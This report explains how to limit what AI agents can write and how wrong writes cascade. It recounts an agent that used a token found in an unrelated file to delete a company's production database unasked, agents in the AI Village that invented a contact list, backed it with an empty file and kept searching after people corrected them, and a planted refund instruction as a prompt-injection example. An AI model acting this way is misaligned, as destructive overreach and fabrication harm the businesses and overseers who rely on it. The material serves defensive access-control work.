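# Limiting what AI agents can change: write permissions, blast radius and cascading failures

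## What write access is and how an agent can misuse it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools. Companies use agents to repair software, answer customers, reconcile accounts and run servers. Most of this work involves writes, which are actions that change state outside the agent, such as creating, editing or deleting data, altering a setting, sending a message or moving money. An agent that can only read may leak what it reads or give its user bad advice, but one that can write may also directly and quickly damage systems that other people depend on.

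Security engineers have spent half a century restricting what programs may write, so much of the technology for restricting agents already exists. But an agent is harder to restrict than an ordinary script, because nobody can read through its actions beforehand to see which files it will touch. The model chooses each action at run time, based on the text it has received so far.

### How an agent acts

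An agent works in a loop. Software around the model, often called a harness, sends the model standing instructions, the user's request and descriptions of the available tools as text. The model replies with text, which may be a tool call. A tool call is a request to run a named function with stated arguments, such as `delete_file` and a path. The harness runs the function, adds the result to the earlier text and sends it all back to the model. The loop continues until the model produces a final answer or the harness stops it.

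The model never accesses a file or database directly. It proposes a call, which the harness can carry out, refuse or hold for a person to review. The target system usually receives only a request and a credential, which is a key, token or password that it accepts as proof of the right to act. Every credential has a scope, the set of actions and resources it permits. If the scope covers the request, the system carries it out, regardless of which program sent it or why.

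Railway is a cloud company that hosts other firms' applications and databases. Programs send it requests through an interface called an API. Railway engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that once a caller authenticates and names an operation, the API runs it. Deployment scripts rely on this behavior, and an agent with a valid token can run operations the same way.

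Many coding agents have a terminal tool, which runs any command the model writes. A list of approved functions does little to restrict an agent if it includes a terminal, because a terminal command can send a request to any system the machine can reach, using any credential stored on the disk.

### Least privilege and blast radius

The classic rule for setting scope is the principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job needs. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Their main reason was that it limits the damage from an accident or error. They also noted that it leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege.

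The rule is hard to apply to an agent because an agent's job changes with each request. The owner of a payroll program can work out once what access its single job needs. With an agent, it is tempting to grant enough access for the most demanding request anyone might make.

Engineers use the term "blast radius" for everything that one wrong action or one misused credential could damage, directly or through connected systems. A refund sent to the wrong customer has a small blast radius, but the credential used to send it may have a very large one if it permits refunds on every order in the shop. Anyone setting limits in advance has to base them on what the credential permits, since nobody yet knows which action will go wrong.

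### Where wrong writes come from

A model can make a wrong write because of its own bad inference. It encounters an error, forms a theory about the cause and acts on that theory. This can happen without an attacker and even when the user's request was clear.

In prompt injection, an outsider supplies the instruction. The model receives one run of text containing its developer's rules, the user's request and every web page, email and support ticket it reads, with no reliable boundary between instructions and other content. Suppose an agent handles refunds, and a customer writes in the complaint form that company policy now requires a full refund of the last ten orders to a new card. If the model obeys, the agent sends the payment system ten valid calls with a valid credential.

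Sometimes the agent does what the user asked, but the request itself was wrong or ambiguous. In *Postgress volume lost*, a post on Railway's support forum, antjanlaban (2026) reported that on 13 April 2026 a Railway customer's database would not start because two storage volumes claimed the same location. While trying to remove one of them through the API, the customer deleted the one with the live data. If the customer had asked an agent to "delete the duplicate volume", the request would not have identified the right one, because each volume duplicated the other's location.

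These causes call for different remedies, but limiting access works against all of them, because a scope check doesn't depend on the reason for a call. Whatever goes wrong upstream, the agent can make only the writes that its credentials permit, so the worst of those writes is the worst that can happen. If the credentials don't permit writes to the production database, then a bad guess, a planted instruction or a sloppy request can't lead the agent to change it.

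An instruction in the prompt, such as "never delete production data", does not change *S*. It makes the model less likely to pick a bad member of *S*, but only to the extent that the model obeys. This is useful, but the remaining risk accumulates over many tasks. If the instruction keeps the chance of a destructive write to *p* per task, and tasks are independent, the chance of at least one such write in *n* tasks is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is one in 10,000 and *n* is 10,000, that is about 63 per cent. This calculation understates the risk from an attacker, who can keep rewording the planted text until some version works.

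Access limits have gaps too. An agent needs some write access to be useful, and it can still make the wrong changes with that access. For example, a refund agent must be able to issue refunds, so it can issue one to the wrong customer. People also misjudge *S*, which contains everything the agent can do with any credential it can get, including credentials nobody meant it to have.

### The PocketOS deletion

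PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026, it was using the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in its staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. Railway hosted both staging and production, the live system that users depend on.

PocketOS founder Jer Crane describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent encountered a credential mismatch in the test environment and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, the unit of storage that holds a database's files. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains from the command line. It was a bearer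 token, meaning that the service accepts it from anyone who presents it. The agent ran a single terminal command that sent Railway's API the token, the operation `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier. Railway's system then deleted the volume, which held the production database. Crane says this took nine seconds.

The next morning, customers arrived at car rental counters and the staff had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his clients reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. He wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes this as a 30-hour outage, which is probably a misreading, since Crane's clients were by then running on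 the old backup.

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April, although published accounts disagree about the day. In a post published on 25 April, Crane dated the deletion to "yesterday afternoon", called that same morning Saturday and described 23 April as the day before the incident. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also gives 24 April. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) calls Sunday the day after the incident, which would put the deletion on Saturday.

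6abc reports that Crane posted on the Sunday that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had stepped in and restored the data within 30 minutes. Cooper later confirmed the figure, counting from when he connected with Crane. That must mean some later contact than their first exchange on X, because Crane had tagged Cooper there within ten minutes of the deletion and quotes a reply from him. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data again. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) says more cautiously that it was restored "apparently in full". Nobody has published an inventory, but Crane's messages mention no missing data, and he had every reason to complain if there was any.

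Much of the press coverage focused on the agent's own explanation. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent listed the rules it had broken and admitted guessing that the deletion would affect only the test environment. That guess may well be the right explanation, but the agent's account is weak evidence for it. Live Science points out that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the conversation in front of them, and Crane's question invited an apology. The command itself, which both companies reproduce, is much stronger evidence.

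### Four questions to ask about any agent

Crane and Railway disagree about what the agent could reach. Crane writes that users can't restrict a Railway token by operation, environment or resource, so every token is in effect a master key. Abdelwahab replies that Railway has four levels of access and that this token had the broadest. Railway's developer reference page, *Public API*, and its guidance on how agents should authenticate describe the levels as follows.

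| Credential | What it reaches | Use that Railway suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Every resource and workspace open to the user | Personal scripts, local development |
| Workspace token | One workspace | A team's shared automation |
| Project token | One environment in one project | Deployments, automation for one service |
| OAuth (a login flow in which the user grants access to an app) | The workspaces or projects that the user selects, at viewer, member or admin level | Third-party apps acting for a user |

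Crane was therefore wrong about environments, because a project token for the test environment could not have touched production. He does have a point about operations, since account, workspace and project tokens differ in where they work, and Railway lists none that permits only domain changes. If PocketOS needed to manage the domains of its live services, even a project token for production might have allowed the volume to be deleted. Abdelwahab also concedes that the right choice was not obvious to users creating a token, and that the easiest option gave too much access. Railway now tells agents and their owners to choose the narrowest token that does the job.

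Critics on social media told Crane that he had given the agent too much access. "Didn't give it access, it found it," he answered, according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. For anyone setting limits, the two come to the same thing. The agent could read the file, the file held the token, and so the agent had the token's full scope. (Whether agents tend to pick more access than a task needs is a separate matter, which researchers have tested.)

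Railway's API checked that the token was valid and ran the deletion without requiring confirmation, as it would have for a deployment script. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as advertising guardrails that can stop commands that would destroy production environments. None of them stopped this one, and he does not establish why. The agent also had written rules. The one it quoted back to Crane forbade destructive commands in git, the tool programmers use to track versions of their code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a cloud volume through an API is not a git command. A careful engineer would apply the rule to that deletion too, but when the rule is in a prompt, it is up to the model whether to do so.

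Crane concludes that such prompts are "advisory, not enforcing" and that enforcement belongs in the API, the token system and the code that handles destructive operations. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security similarly calls the case an access control failure in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*. His company sells access control, so he has an interest in saying this, but the facts support him. Checks built into software can also fail. Crane cites a Cursor employee's admission in December 2025 of a critical bug in Plan Mode, a setting meant to restrict the agent to reading until the user approves a plan. In that case, the agent had kept running commands after the user told it not to run anything.

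PocketOS's clients depended on the data for bookings, and their own customers depended on the clients. Restoring the old backup also left firms that had signed up in the previous three months without accounts in the database, while Stripe, the payment company, went on billing them. Crane expected that mismatch alone to take weeks to clean up.

Deleting the volume also appeared to delete its backups. Crane believed that Railway kept them inside the volume and that they were gone. He had reason to think so, because Railway's help page *Backups* warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Early reports repeated his belief, including Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, but Railway's later account supersedes them. According to Abdelwahab, the older API route performed a cascading delete, in which removing one record also removes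 the records linked to it, and this made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway also keeps separate "disaster backups" off site, whether or not a customer has set up any backups. Abdelwahab does not specify which copy Railway used.

Railway customers could undo a volume deletion made through the dashboard, but not one made through the API. Railway had introduced a 48-hour grace period in which a customer could recover a deleted volume with one click (*Restore Deleted Volumes*, 2025). After the deletion of 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS lost its volume, a Railway employee told antjanlaban that the grace period covered only deletions made in the dashboard and that `volumeDelete` was immediate and permanent. The thread records no recovery, and a bot later closed it for inactivity. Railway therefore knew that the API bypassed its safeguard before an agent made the same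 call.

Railway closed that gap the week after the PocketOS deletion. *Changelog #0288* announces that volume deletions through the API now wait 48 hours as well, and Abdelwahab adds that the company has delayed the deletion of backups too. He writes that the issue cannot recur, which may be true for this particular call if someone notices within two days. But an agent with a database password can still empty the tables inside the volume with ordinary database commands, which the delay does not cover.

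## How one wrong write spreads through connected systems

Delaying the deletion of a volume works because the data stays intact during the delay. An ordinary edit usually has no such delay. Within seconds of an agent changing a price or a setting, other programs may have copied the new value, acted on it or passed it on. Engineers call a failure that spreads this way a cascade.

OWASP (2025), known for its lists of common software flaws, includes cascading failures in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*. SC Media reports that OWASP describes them as an initial defect amplified until it affects the whole system, with visible symptoms such as problems spreading rapidly and crossing from one customer to another. SecureFlag's *Cascading Failures Vulnerability in LLM* adds that the entry covers how a problem spreads, while other entries cover its original cause. By that distinction,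 the deletion of PocketOS's volume was the cause, and the mismatch between Stripe's billing and the restored database was part of the cascade.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalog of documented agent failures, uses a looser rule. It applies OWASP's code for cascading failures when a fault spreads beyond its origin across agents, sessions, workflows or a fleet. A fault that reaches one more session would qualify, so the label is a weak indicator of severity. The registry describes its codes as an index of mechanisms and cautions against using them to estimate real-world risk.

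### Routes through ordinary software

Operators keep several copies of a database so that service continues when a machine fails. Replication sends every change, including wrong ones, to every copy, often in under a second. The copies therefore protect against a broken disk but not against bad data. Replication also hides the error, because an engineer who compares two copies will find the same wrong value in both. An operator can preserve a copy without the error by deliberately keeping it an hour or so behind the others and disconnecting it before the bad change arrives.

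Companies also synchronize records between different applications, for example from a shop's product database to an outside marketplace. A connector program reads changes on one side and writes them on the other, at once or every few minutes. The receiving application usually records the connector as the author of the change, so the agent doesn't appear in its log. If the connector works in both directions, it may later overwrite a correction with the wrong value from the other side. The connector is the natural place to stop the spread, since it can reject values outside a set range or pause when far more records change than usual.

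Many systems announce a change by publishing an event, a short message such as "price changed" that other programs subscribe to. All the subscribers can react at once without a person starting any of them. The publisher doesn't need to know who subscribes, so it's easy to add a subscriber but hard to list them all. Even if the change was a mistake, nothing looks wrong in the logs, because each subscriber handles the message as its owner intended. Events normally wait in a queue before a subscriber handles them, and an operator can hold them there. Holding them matters most when the subscribers send emails or move money.

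Shared configuration affects more programs at once than most records do. A single setting may determine which address thousands of services contact or how many requests they accept, and they can pick up a new value without anyone installing new code. The fault may not appear until a service first runs the code that uses the setting. When the service then fails, its engineers see that nobody has changed its code and look elsewhere for the cause. Operators can stop a bad setting by checking the value before publishing it, and they can release it to a few services first. A service can also protect itself by keeping its last valid setting when the new one makes no sense.

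Deletion spreads through the links between records. With a cascading delete like Railway's, removing one customer can also remove that customer's orders. The command specifies only the customer, and many databases report only the number of customers removed. The database's designer can prevent this by blocking the deletion of any record that others depend on. Another option is to mark records as deleted and remove them later.

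Retries spread the failure without spreading the wrong value. When a service stops answering, programs that depend on it try again. If three layers of software each make up to four attempts, one user request can become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests to the service at the bottom. The service then faces its heaviest load just as it recovers, and the overload makes it look as if the original fault was never fixed. The usual remedy is exponential backoff, in which each program waits longer after every failure. Each wait also needs a random element so that the programs don't all retry at the same time.

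Overload can spread without retries too. Google Cloud's report on a network failure in its us-west1 region describes automated rerouting that failed to move traffic to spare capacity. The resulting congestion slowed core databases, and then storage and identity services that depended on them began to time out.

### A wrong price over one day

Suppose an online shop sells a coffee machine for €480. An agent updating prices from a supplier's file misplaces the decimal point and writes €48. The write is technically valid because the agent is allowed to change prices and €48 is a permissible price. An employee notices the error at 15:00 and restores the correct price.

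| Time | What happens | Does restoring €480 repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The website and all database copies show €48 | Yes, once temporary copies of the page expire |
| 09:02 | A "price dropped" event starts an email to 6,000 customers | No, the emails are in their inboxes |
| 09:15 | A connector lists the machine at €48 on an outside marketplace | Only for later buyers, after the next synchronization |
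| 10:00 | Orders arrive, and each one stores its own copy of the price | No |
| 11:00 | The billing program charges cards and issues invoices | No, the shop must cancel or amend each sale |
| 12:00 | Low stock leads the purchasing program to order 200 more machines | No, the supplier has the order |
| 13:00 | The warehouse ships the first parcels | No |
| 01:00 | The nightly report shows record sales, and the purchasing forecast rises | No, because the report reads the orders |

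By 15:00 the shop has sold 150 machines at €432 each below the right price. If it honors every sale, the wrong write will cost it €64,800 in revenue.

Correcting the price also fixes the effects in programs that read it afresh each time. Staff have to find the programs that stored the price or acted on it and repair those effects separately. The order of repairs matters too, because rerunning the nightly report before anyone has amended the orders would produce the same wrong total.

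The correction is also a write, so it spreads along the same routes. Restoring the price to €480 publishes another price event, and a program that matches competitors' prices or updates advertisements may respond to it. The purchasing program has no new trigger, because it responded to low stock and the stock is still low.

A wrong stock figure is hard to spot. If the agent records 500 units when the shop has five, the website sells units that don't exist, customers get emails with delivery dates, and the purchasing program orders nothing. Every screen looks normal until a warehouse worker finds an empty shelf.

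### AWS, October 2025

Two large cloud outages in 2025 show how far ordinary automation can spread a wrong write. Neither involved an AI agent.

The first disruption hit the Northern Virginia region of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, on the night of 19 October. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) gives an unusually full account, using Pacific time. DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through DNS, the directory that translates names into network addresses, and AWS updates DynamoDB's DNS records automatically.

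A program called the DNS Planner regularly writes a plan that specifies which machines should receive DynamoDB's traffic. Three copies of a second program, the DNS Enactor, independently apply the plans to the live directory. Before an Enactor begins applying a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the one in force.

That night, one Enactor passed this check and then ran into unusually long delays. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans. A second Enactor applied one of these and began a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied. At that moment the delayed Enactor, whose check was now long out of date, reached DynamoDB's main regional address and wrote its old plan over the new one. The clean-up then deleted the old plan, which had just become the live one, and so removed every network address for DynamoDB's main entry point in the region. The deletion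 also left the system in a state where no Enactor could apply another plan, so people had to repair it by hand.

Engineers restored the DNS records at 2:25 a.m., two hours and 37 minutes after the failure began, but the disruption as a whole lasted almost 12 more hours, until 2:20 p.m.

EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, depended on DynamoDB for its bookkeeping. Its management program holds a lease on each physical server and renews it with a check every few minutes. Those checks failed during the outage, so leases gradually expired. Existing virtual servers kept running, but EC2 couldn't start new ones on a machine without a lease. When DynamoDB recovered, the program tried to renew leases across the whole fleet. So many renewals were needed that attempts timed out, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and says it had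 no established procedure for recovering from it. Engineers limited incoming work and restarted some of the management machines at 4:14 a.m., and all the leases were restored by 5:28.

A backlog of network settings then built up, so many new servers started without working connections. The health checks for AWS's load balancers, which distribute traffic between servers, tested some of these servers too early. The checks failed, passed and failed again, removing healthy equipment from service and putting it back. This overloaded the checking system and triggered an automatic failover, which was meant to route traffic around broken equipment but removed more working capacity. Connection errors subsided after engineers switched the failover off at 9:36 a.m.

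Some of the dependencies were hard to foresee. A defect made Redshift, a data analysis service, call an identity service in Northern Virginia, so its customers in every region temporarily lost one way of signing in to run queries. The AWS support site moved to another region as designed, but an account data system began returning invalid responses. The site's designers had planned for that system to fail outright but not to return wrong data, so the site locked out legitimate customers.

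### Google Cloud, June 2025

The Google outage began with a faulty record, not a race between two programs. Google (2025) initially attributed it to an invalid automated quota update that its systems distributed worldwide on 12 June. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a customer's status page, reproduces Google's later, fuller report. There, Google says only that a "policy change was inserted", and mentions that it afterwards froze manual policy pushes. The report does not specify whether a program or a person supplied the faulty data, but automatic replication clearly spread it.

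A Google program called Service Control checks whether each incoming request is authorized and within the customer's quota. On 29 May, Google added a feature to it and, as a sensible precaution, installed the new code region by region. The faulty part of the code ran only in response to a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made such a change during the rollout, so the fault reached every region undetected.

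On 12 June, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy with unintended blank fields entered the database. Replication copied it around the world within seconds. In each region, Service Control read the blank fields, reached the faulty code, crashed, restarted and crashed again. Google had released the code gradually but didn't catch the fault, because the data that triggered it went out everywhere at once.

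Engineers identified the cause within ten minutes and had finished applying the new feature's off switch everywhere within 40 minutes. Smaller regions recovered first. In us-central1, a large region, copies of Service Control restarted without randomized backoff, all read the same database table at once, and overloaded it. Full recovery there took up to two hours and 40 minutes.

Google's list of affected services includes more than 70 cloud products and ten Workspace products, among them Gmail and Google Drive. The failure then spread to customers' businesses. Ventrata reported trouble with web checkout orders and payment processing. GitLab's *Incident Review* (2025) records a Severity 1 disruption to its software hosting service that lasted two hours and 56 minutes. Google took about an hour to post its first notice because the outage had also disabled its status page. Some customers also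 lost their monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud.

### What carries over to agents

The delay that made AWS's check fail is likely to be longer for an agent. An agent may read a stock figure, spend several minutes on other steps and then write a new figure based on the old one. If a customer buys the last item in between, the agent's write erases that sale from the count. The fix for both kinds of program is for the database to accept a write only if the record hasn't changed since the program read it.

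Both outages also show why an agent's owner should not expect a quick correction to end the failure. Queues, expired leases and restarting programs can prolong it after the original value has been fixed. Responders may need to slow those programs down before the system can recover. To do that, they must know the programs exist and have a way to reach them that doesn't depend on the broken system.

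As one remedy, Google plans to make Service Control "fail open", meaning that requests still go through if one of its checks breaks. That is reasonable for a quota, where the worst result may be some excess use. But if the check is there to stop an agent from deleting customer records, failing open would let the deletions through whenever the check broke.

Few agents can write to the systems that run an entire cloud region, and a small company's agent would normally cause a much smaller failure than a regional outage. But the size of the cascade depends on which systems read the changed record, so even a small company risks a large one if it gives an agent write access to a setting that all its services share.

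### Errors passed between agents

When one agent passes an erroneous output to another, the second may treat it as valid input. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call this a cascading reliability failure in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework they wrote at Gradient Institute, an Australian research organization, for the Australian government. Their definition does not require an attacker to be involved.

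Errors spread quickly because there is no person between the steps, and they are hard to notice because a wrong statement in a well-written handoff looks like a right one. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) adds that an error seems more authoritative each time an agent relays it. By the third agent, a guess may appear as an established finding, with none of the original doubt.

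Reid and colleagues identify three conditions that make such failures more likely. The first is that agents communicate in free-form text, where errors can take many valid-looking forms. The second is that the agents are built on the same model, so they tend to share its blind spots. The third is that nothing checks the final result against the user's original request, even though each agent may do its own piece correctly and still contribute to the wrong outcome. In their table of risk factors, they also link cascades to conformity bias, models' tendency to defer to an apparent consensus.

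Successive reviews catch fewer errors when the reviewing agents share blind spots. Suppose three agents review a document in turn, and each catches 30 per cent of errors. If their misses are independent, about 34 per cent of errors (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) get past all three. If they all miss the same errors, 70 per cent get through, and the second and third reviews add nothing. Real systems probably fall in between. The framework cites work by Kim and colleagues on more than 350 models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. The models answered questions separately, so the finding supports the premise that models share errors but does not measure how errors cascade from one agent to the next.

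A study by Barrak, also cited in the framework, provides more direct evidence. It examined a pipeline in which one agent planned, another carried out the plan and a third criticized the result. A flawed plan was the largest single predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. These results support the claim that errors survive handoffs, but they come from an experiment with one arrangement of agents and do not establish how often this happens in companies.

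The framework also describes a case outside a controlled experiment. In mid-2025, several agents were organizing an event in the AI Village, a public project in which models from different companies share a digital workspace. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested it was an export of the list, and other agents took the file as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for the list over four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist, and each agent lost more than eight hours.

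The empty file mattered more than the original invention because it turned a claim in a conversation into an object in shared storage, where agents could find it without reading the conversation. The case also weakens the advice to use a mix of models, since this group was already mixed. Reid and colleagues acknowledge this and call diversity a real but limited barrier.

Their broader account rests more on argument. They write that an error's consequences often broaden at each step, but the pipeline study and the Village case show only that errors persist. They illustrate their account with a travel assistant that books a flight from the wrong city. They recommend fixed fields for handoffs, checks on intermediate results and a final check against the user's request, but give no figures for how much any of these reduces cascades. In an earlier report, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed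 LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) listed "limited precedent" among the difficulties of governing such systems.

Fixed fields also miss wrong values that fit the expected format. They would have exposed the missing departure city in the travel example, because the field would have been empty. But a price field accepts €48 as readily as €480, so it would have passed on the coffee machine's wrong price.

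Other work suggests that the way agents are arranged affects how errors spread. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical agents, reports that the Medsentry project found agents working from a shared pool the most vulnerable to cascades, while decentralized arrangements absorbed local errors. The Village's shared files fit that pattern. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes an attack in which one poisoned file spread harmful behavior across several agents.

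These findings suggest that shared storage is a good place to stop the spread. If every file includes a record of who created it and from what source, an agent or a person can tell an export from an empty placeholder. Independent checks at each handoff can also help. The clinical survey cites a study in which structured peer review among agents cut ethical violations by 89 per cent. This doesn't contradict Barrak's result, because the two measure different things. A reviewer may be able to see an ethical violation in the text itself, but often can't recognize a wrong price or an invented list without checking the source.

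### Whether agents make cascades worse

Ordinary automation could already cause worldwide cascading failures faster than people could respond. Google's faulty policy reached every region within seconds, and AWS's own recovery mechanisms prolonged its outage. Adversa AI, a company that sells AI security services, argues that circuit breakers and human operators typically keep ordinary software errors local, and that agents fundamentally change this. The first claim overstates how well those safeguards work.

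Speed is a weak reason to think a wrong write is worse when an agent makes it. An agent has to wait for a model to generate text before each action, so it is slower than database replication. Once the write has gone through, replication, events and retries spread its effects as fast as they would any other program's.

A better reason is that an agent, unlike a script, chooses its actions at run time. It may combine its tools in an order nobody considered, or find a credential that its owner had forgotten, as the PocketOS agent did. This makes the start of the path harder to predict. Later steps differ less, because the programs that react to a write are mostly ordinary software whose connections engineers can trace in principle, though even expert operators at AWS and Google have missed some of them.

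Agents also handle bad input differently from conventional programs. A billing program that expects a number will usually reject a sentence, which stops the error from spreading, whereas an agent tends to interpret the sentence and carry on. This flexibility could help, because an agent might notice that €48 is an implausible price for a coffee machine and the billing program would not, but Barrak's result gives little reason to rely on that.

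Perhaps the most important difference between agents and conventional programs is how they respond to errors. A conventional program that can't complete a request typically repeats it or stops, while an agent may try something else. At PocketOS, a credential mismatch in the test environment led the agent to delete a volume. During an outage, a fleet of agents could meet thousands of errors at once and respond with new writes, each of which could have further effects. Retries would then add wrong changes as well as extra load. This is an inference from how agents work and from single cases, but an operator could test it by deliberately introducing faults. The military testing paper recommends doing this at the points where agents delegate work, with instruments to record where each fault goes. Running the same faults through an agent and the script it replaced would show how much of the spread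 the agent adds.

Agents act through the same interfaces as older automation, so a connector, queue or configuration service can refuse or hold a write whether an agent or other software produced it. Operators can therefore use existing controls for ordinary software, but those controls have to cover every route the agent's credentials give it access to, including routes its assigned task would never use.

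## Listing what an agent can change and estimating the damage

An operator first lists every credential the agent can obtain. For each one, the operator checks what it permits in the system that accepts it and marks any right to create, edit or delete resources or to change permissions. The operator then adds whatever depends on each resource and notes whether anyone could reverse each change.

This inventory shows the most damage an agent could do. Estimating how much damage to expect is harder, and the usual formulas need numbers that operators mostly have to guess.

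### Finding the credentials

The search should run inside the agent's own environment and under its user account, so that it covers the files and open sessions available to the agent. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) includes a useful list of places to look. It tests a vault that is meant to keep credentials away from the code an agent runs. The test code looks for credentials in the environment variables (settings that a program inherits from whatever started it), the file where the operating system exposes those variables, 12 well-known file paths, the folders where servers keep secrets, and the metadata addresses of Amazon's and Google's clouds.

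Metadata addresses are easy to forget because there is no file to find. A program on a cloud server can use such an address to get temporary credentials for the role that the owner assigned to the server. Any agent on the server can inherit this role. If an engineer once expanded the role's permissions so that another program could delete old backups, the agent can delete backups too.

An agent on a laptop often inherits whatever access the user has. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes this for skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent. Many skills run directly on the user's machine and can read environment variables and cloud credential files without explicit permission. Logged-in sessions need a separate check because a command-line program may stay logged in to a cloud account for months, and a browser the agent controls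 may have the payment provider open in another tab.

Searching by name misses some secrets. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes an option in Anthropic's coding agent that removes credentials from the environment of the programs the agent starts. The option recognizes a credential by its name or the shape of its value, so it misses any whose name and value both look ordinary. It also leaves GitHub tokens in place. A scanner that works the same way will undercount credentials. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) treats the standard locations for credentials, such as cloud logins and package-publishing tokens, as secret regardless of file names. It also suggests planting a fake variable for each name pattern and checking that no command receives it, although this tests only the patterns the filter's designer thought of.

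Forgotten tokens are easier to find by starting from each important system and listing the tokens it has issued and when each was last used. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey of public code on GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Of these secrets, 2,117 were still valid. The paper also cites an analysis of 5,205 MCP servers, the programs that offer the tools. It found that 53 per cent of them relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens, which often work until someone revokes them.

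Some credentials give access to others. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) counts delegated tokens and services that will act for the agent as part of its blast radius, and notes that some services can issue new credentials. The operator therefore adds each newly reachable credential to the list and searches again, until a search finds no new ones. The right to change permissions deserves particular attention because an agent that holds it may be able to grant itself the other rights.

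### From credentials to possible changes

A credential can permit more than it was created for, as PocketOS's domain token did. The operator therefore has to check its rights in the system that accepts it, including any that the account inherits from a group or an organization-wide role. If nobody can establish what a credential permits, it is safest to list it as permitting everything.

Suppose the agent that mispriced the coffee machine runs on a cloud server that an employee also uses to issue refunds. The inventory might look like this.

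| Credential and where the agent finds it | What it permits | What depends on those resources | Can the shop reverse a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop key, in the agent's settings | Edit any product | Website, marketplace connector, price emails, purchasing | Prices yes, emails and shipped orders no |
| Database password, in an old backup script | Create, edit and delete in every live table | Almost every program in the shop | From a backup, losing later changes |
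| Cloud role, from the metadata address | Delete stored files, issue new credentials | Product images, backups | Not if the backups go too |
| Browser session with the payment provider | Create refunds and supplier payments | Customers' and suppliers' accounts | Only if the recipient returns the money |

The agent's task needs only the first row.

The inventory should list outcomes rather than tools, because an agent may have several ways to bring about the same change. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) lists 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the working folder, and tests which of them three coding agents could bring about in each mode. OpenCode's Plan mode restricts the file-editing tool but leaves the terminal available, so the agent could still bring about the same 537 outcomes as in the ordinary Build mode. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the terminal, and the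 agent could bring about only 76 outcomes, compared with 552 in its other modes. The totals depend on which outcomes the researchers included, so the comparison between modes is more informative than any single count.

It also helps to record whether the agent can cause each outcome alone. OpenAI's Codex could reach 599 outcomes with full access and 597 in its approval modes, so a list of reachable outcomes would show almost no difference. But 279 of the 597 required the user or a reviewing model to take part.

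Engineers draw a dependency graph, with an arrow from each service to every service it relies on. Damage travels against the arrows, from a broken service to those that rely on it. Logs of live requests show many of the dependencies, but they miss those of a report that runs once a quarter and those nobody intended, such as Redshift's reliance on an identity service in Northern Virginia. The operator also has to check connectors and event subscriptions, and ask the owners of shared data who copies it.

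Labeling an action as reversible or irreversible is rarely enough. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, argue that the relevant properties don't fit on a single scale between the two. Deleting a record may be permanent, but retrying the deletion does no further harm. Adding ten units to a stock count is easy to reverse, but a retry adds another ten. They also give the case of a supplier who acts on an offer before the sender withdraws it. Withdrawing the offer doesn't undo what the supplier did. A useful entry therefore states how to reverse the action, any deadline for doing so, and what effects would remain afterwards.

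### Write actions behind harmless labels

MCP servers can label a tool as read-only or destructive, but many tools have no label, so copying the labels would leave the inventory incomplete. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools on the remote servers they could reach in MCP's official registry and found that 26.0 per cent had no label. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026), the figure was 58.8 per cent of 2,766 tools. Much of the difference between the two figures comes from one publisher that supplied 45 per cent of the tools in the larger count and labeled every one. Without that publisher, the unlabeled share in the larger count rises to 47.2 per cent.

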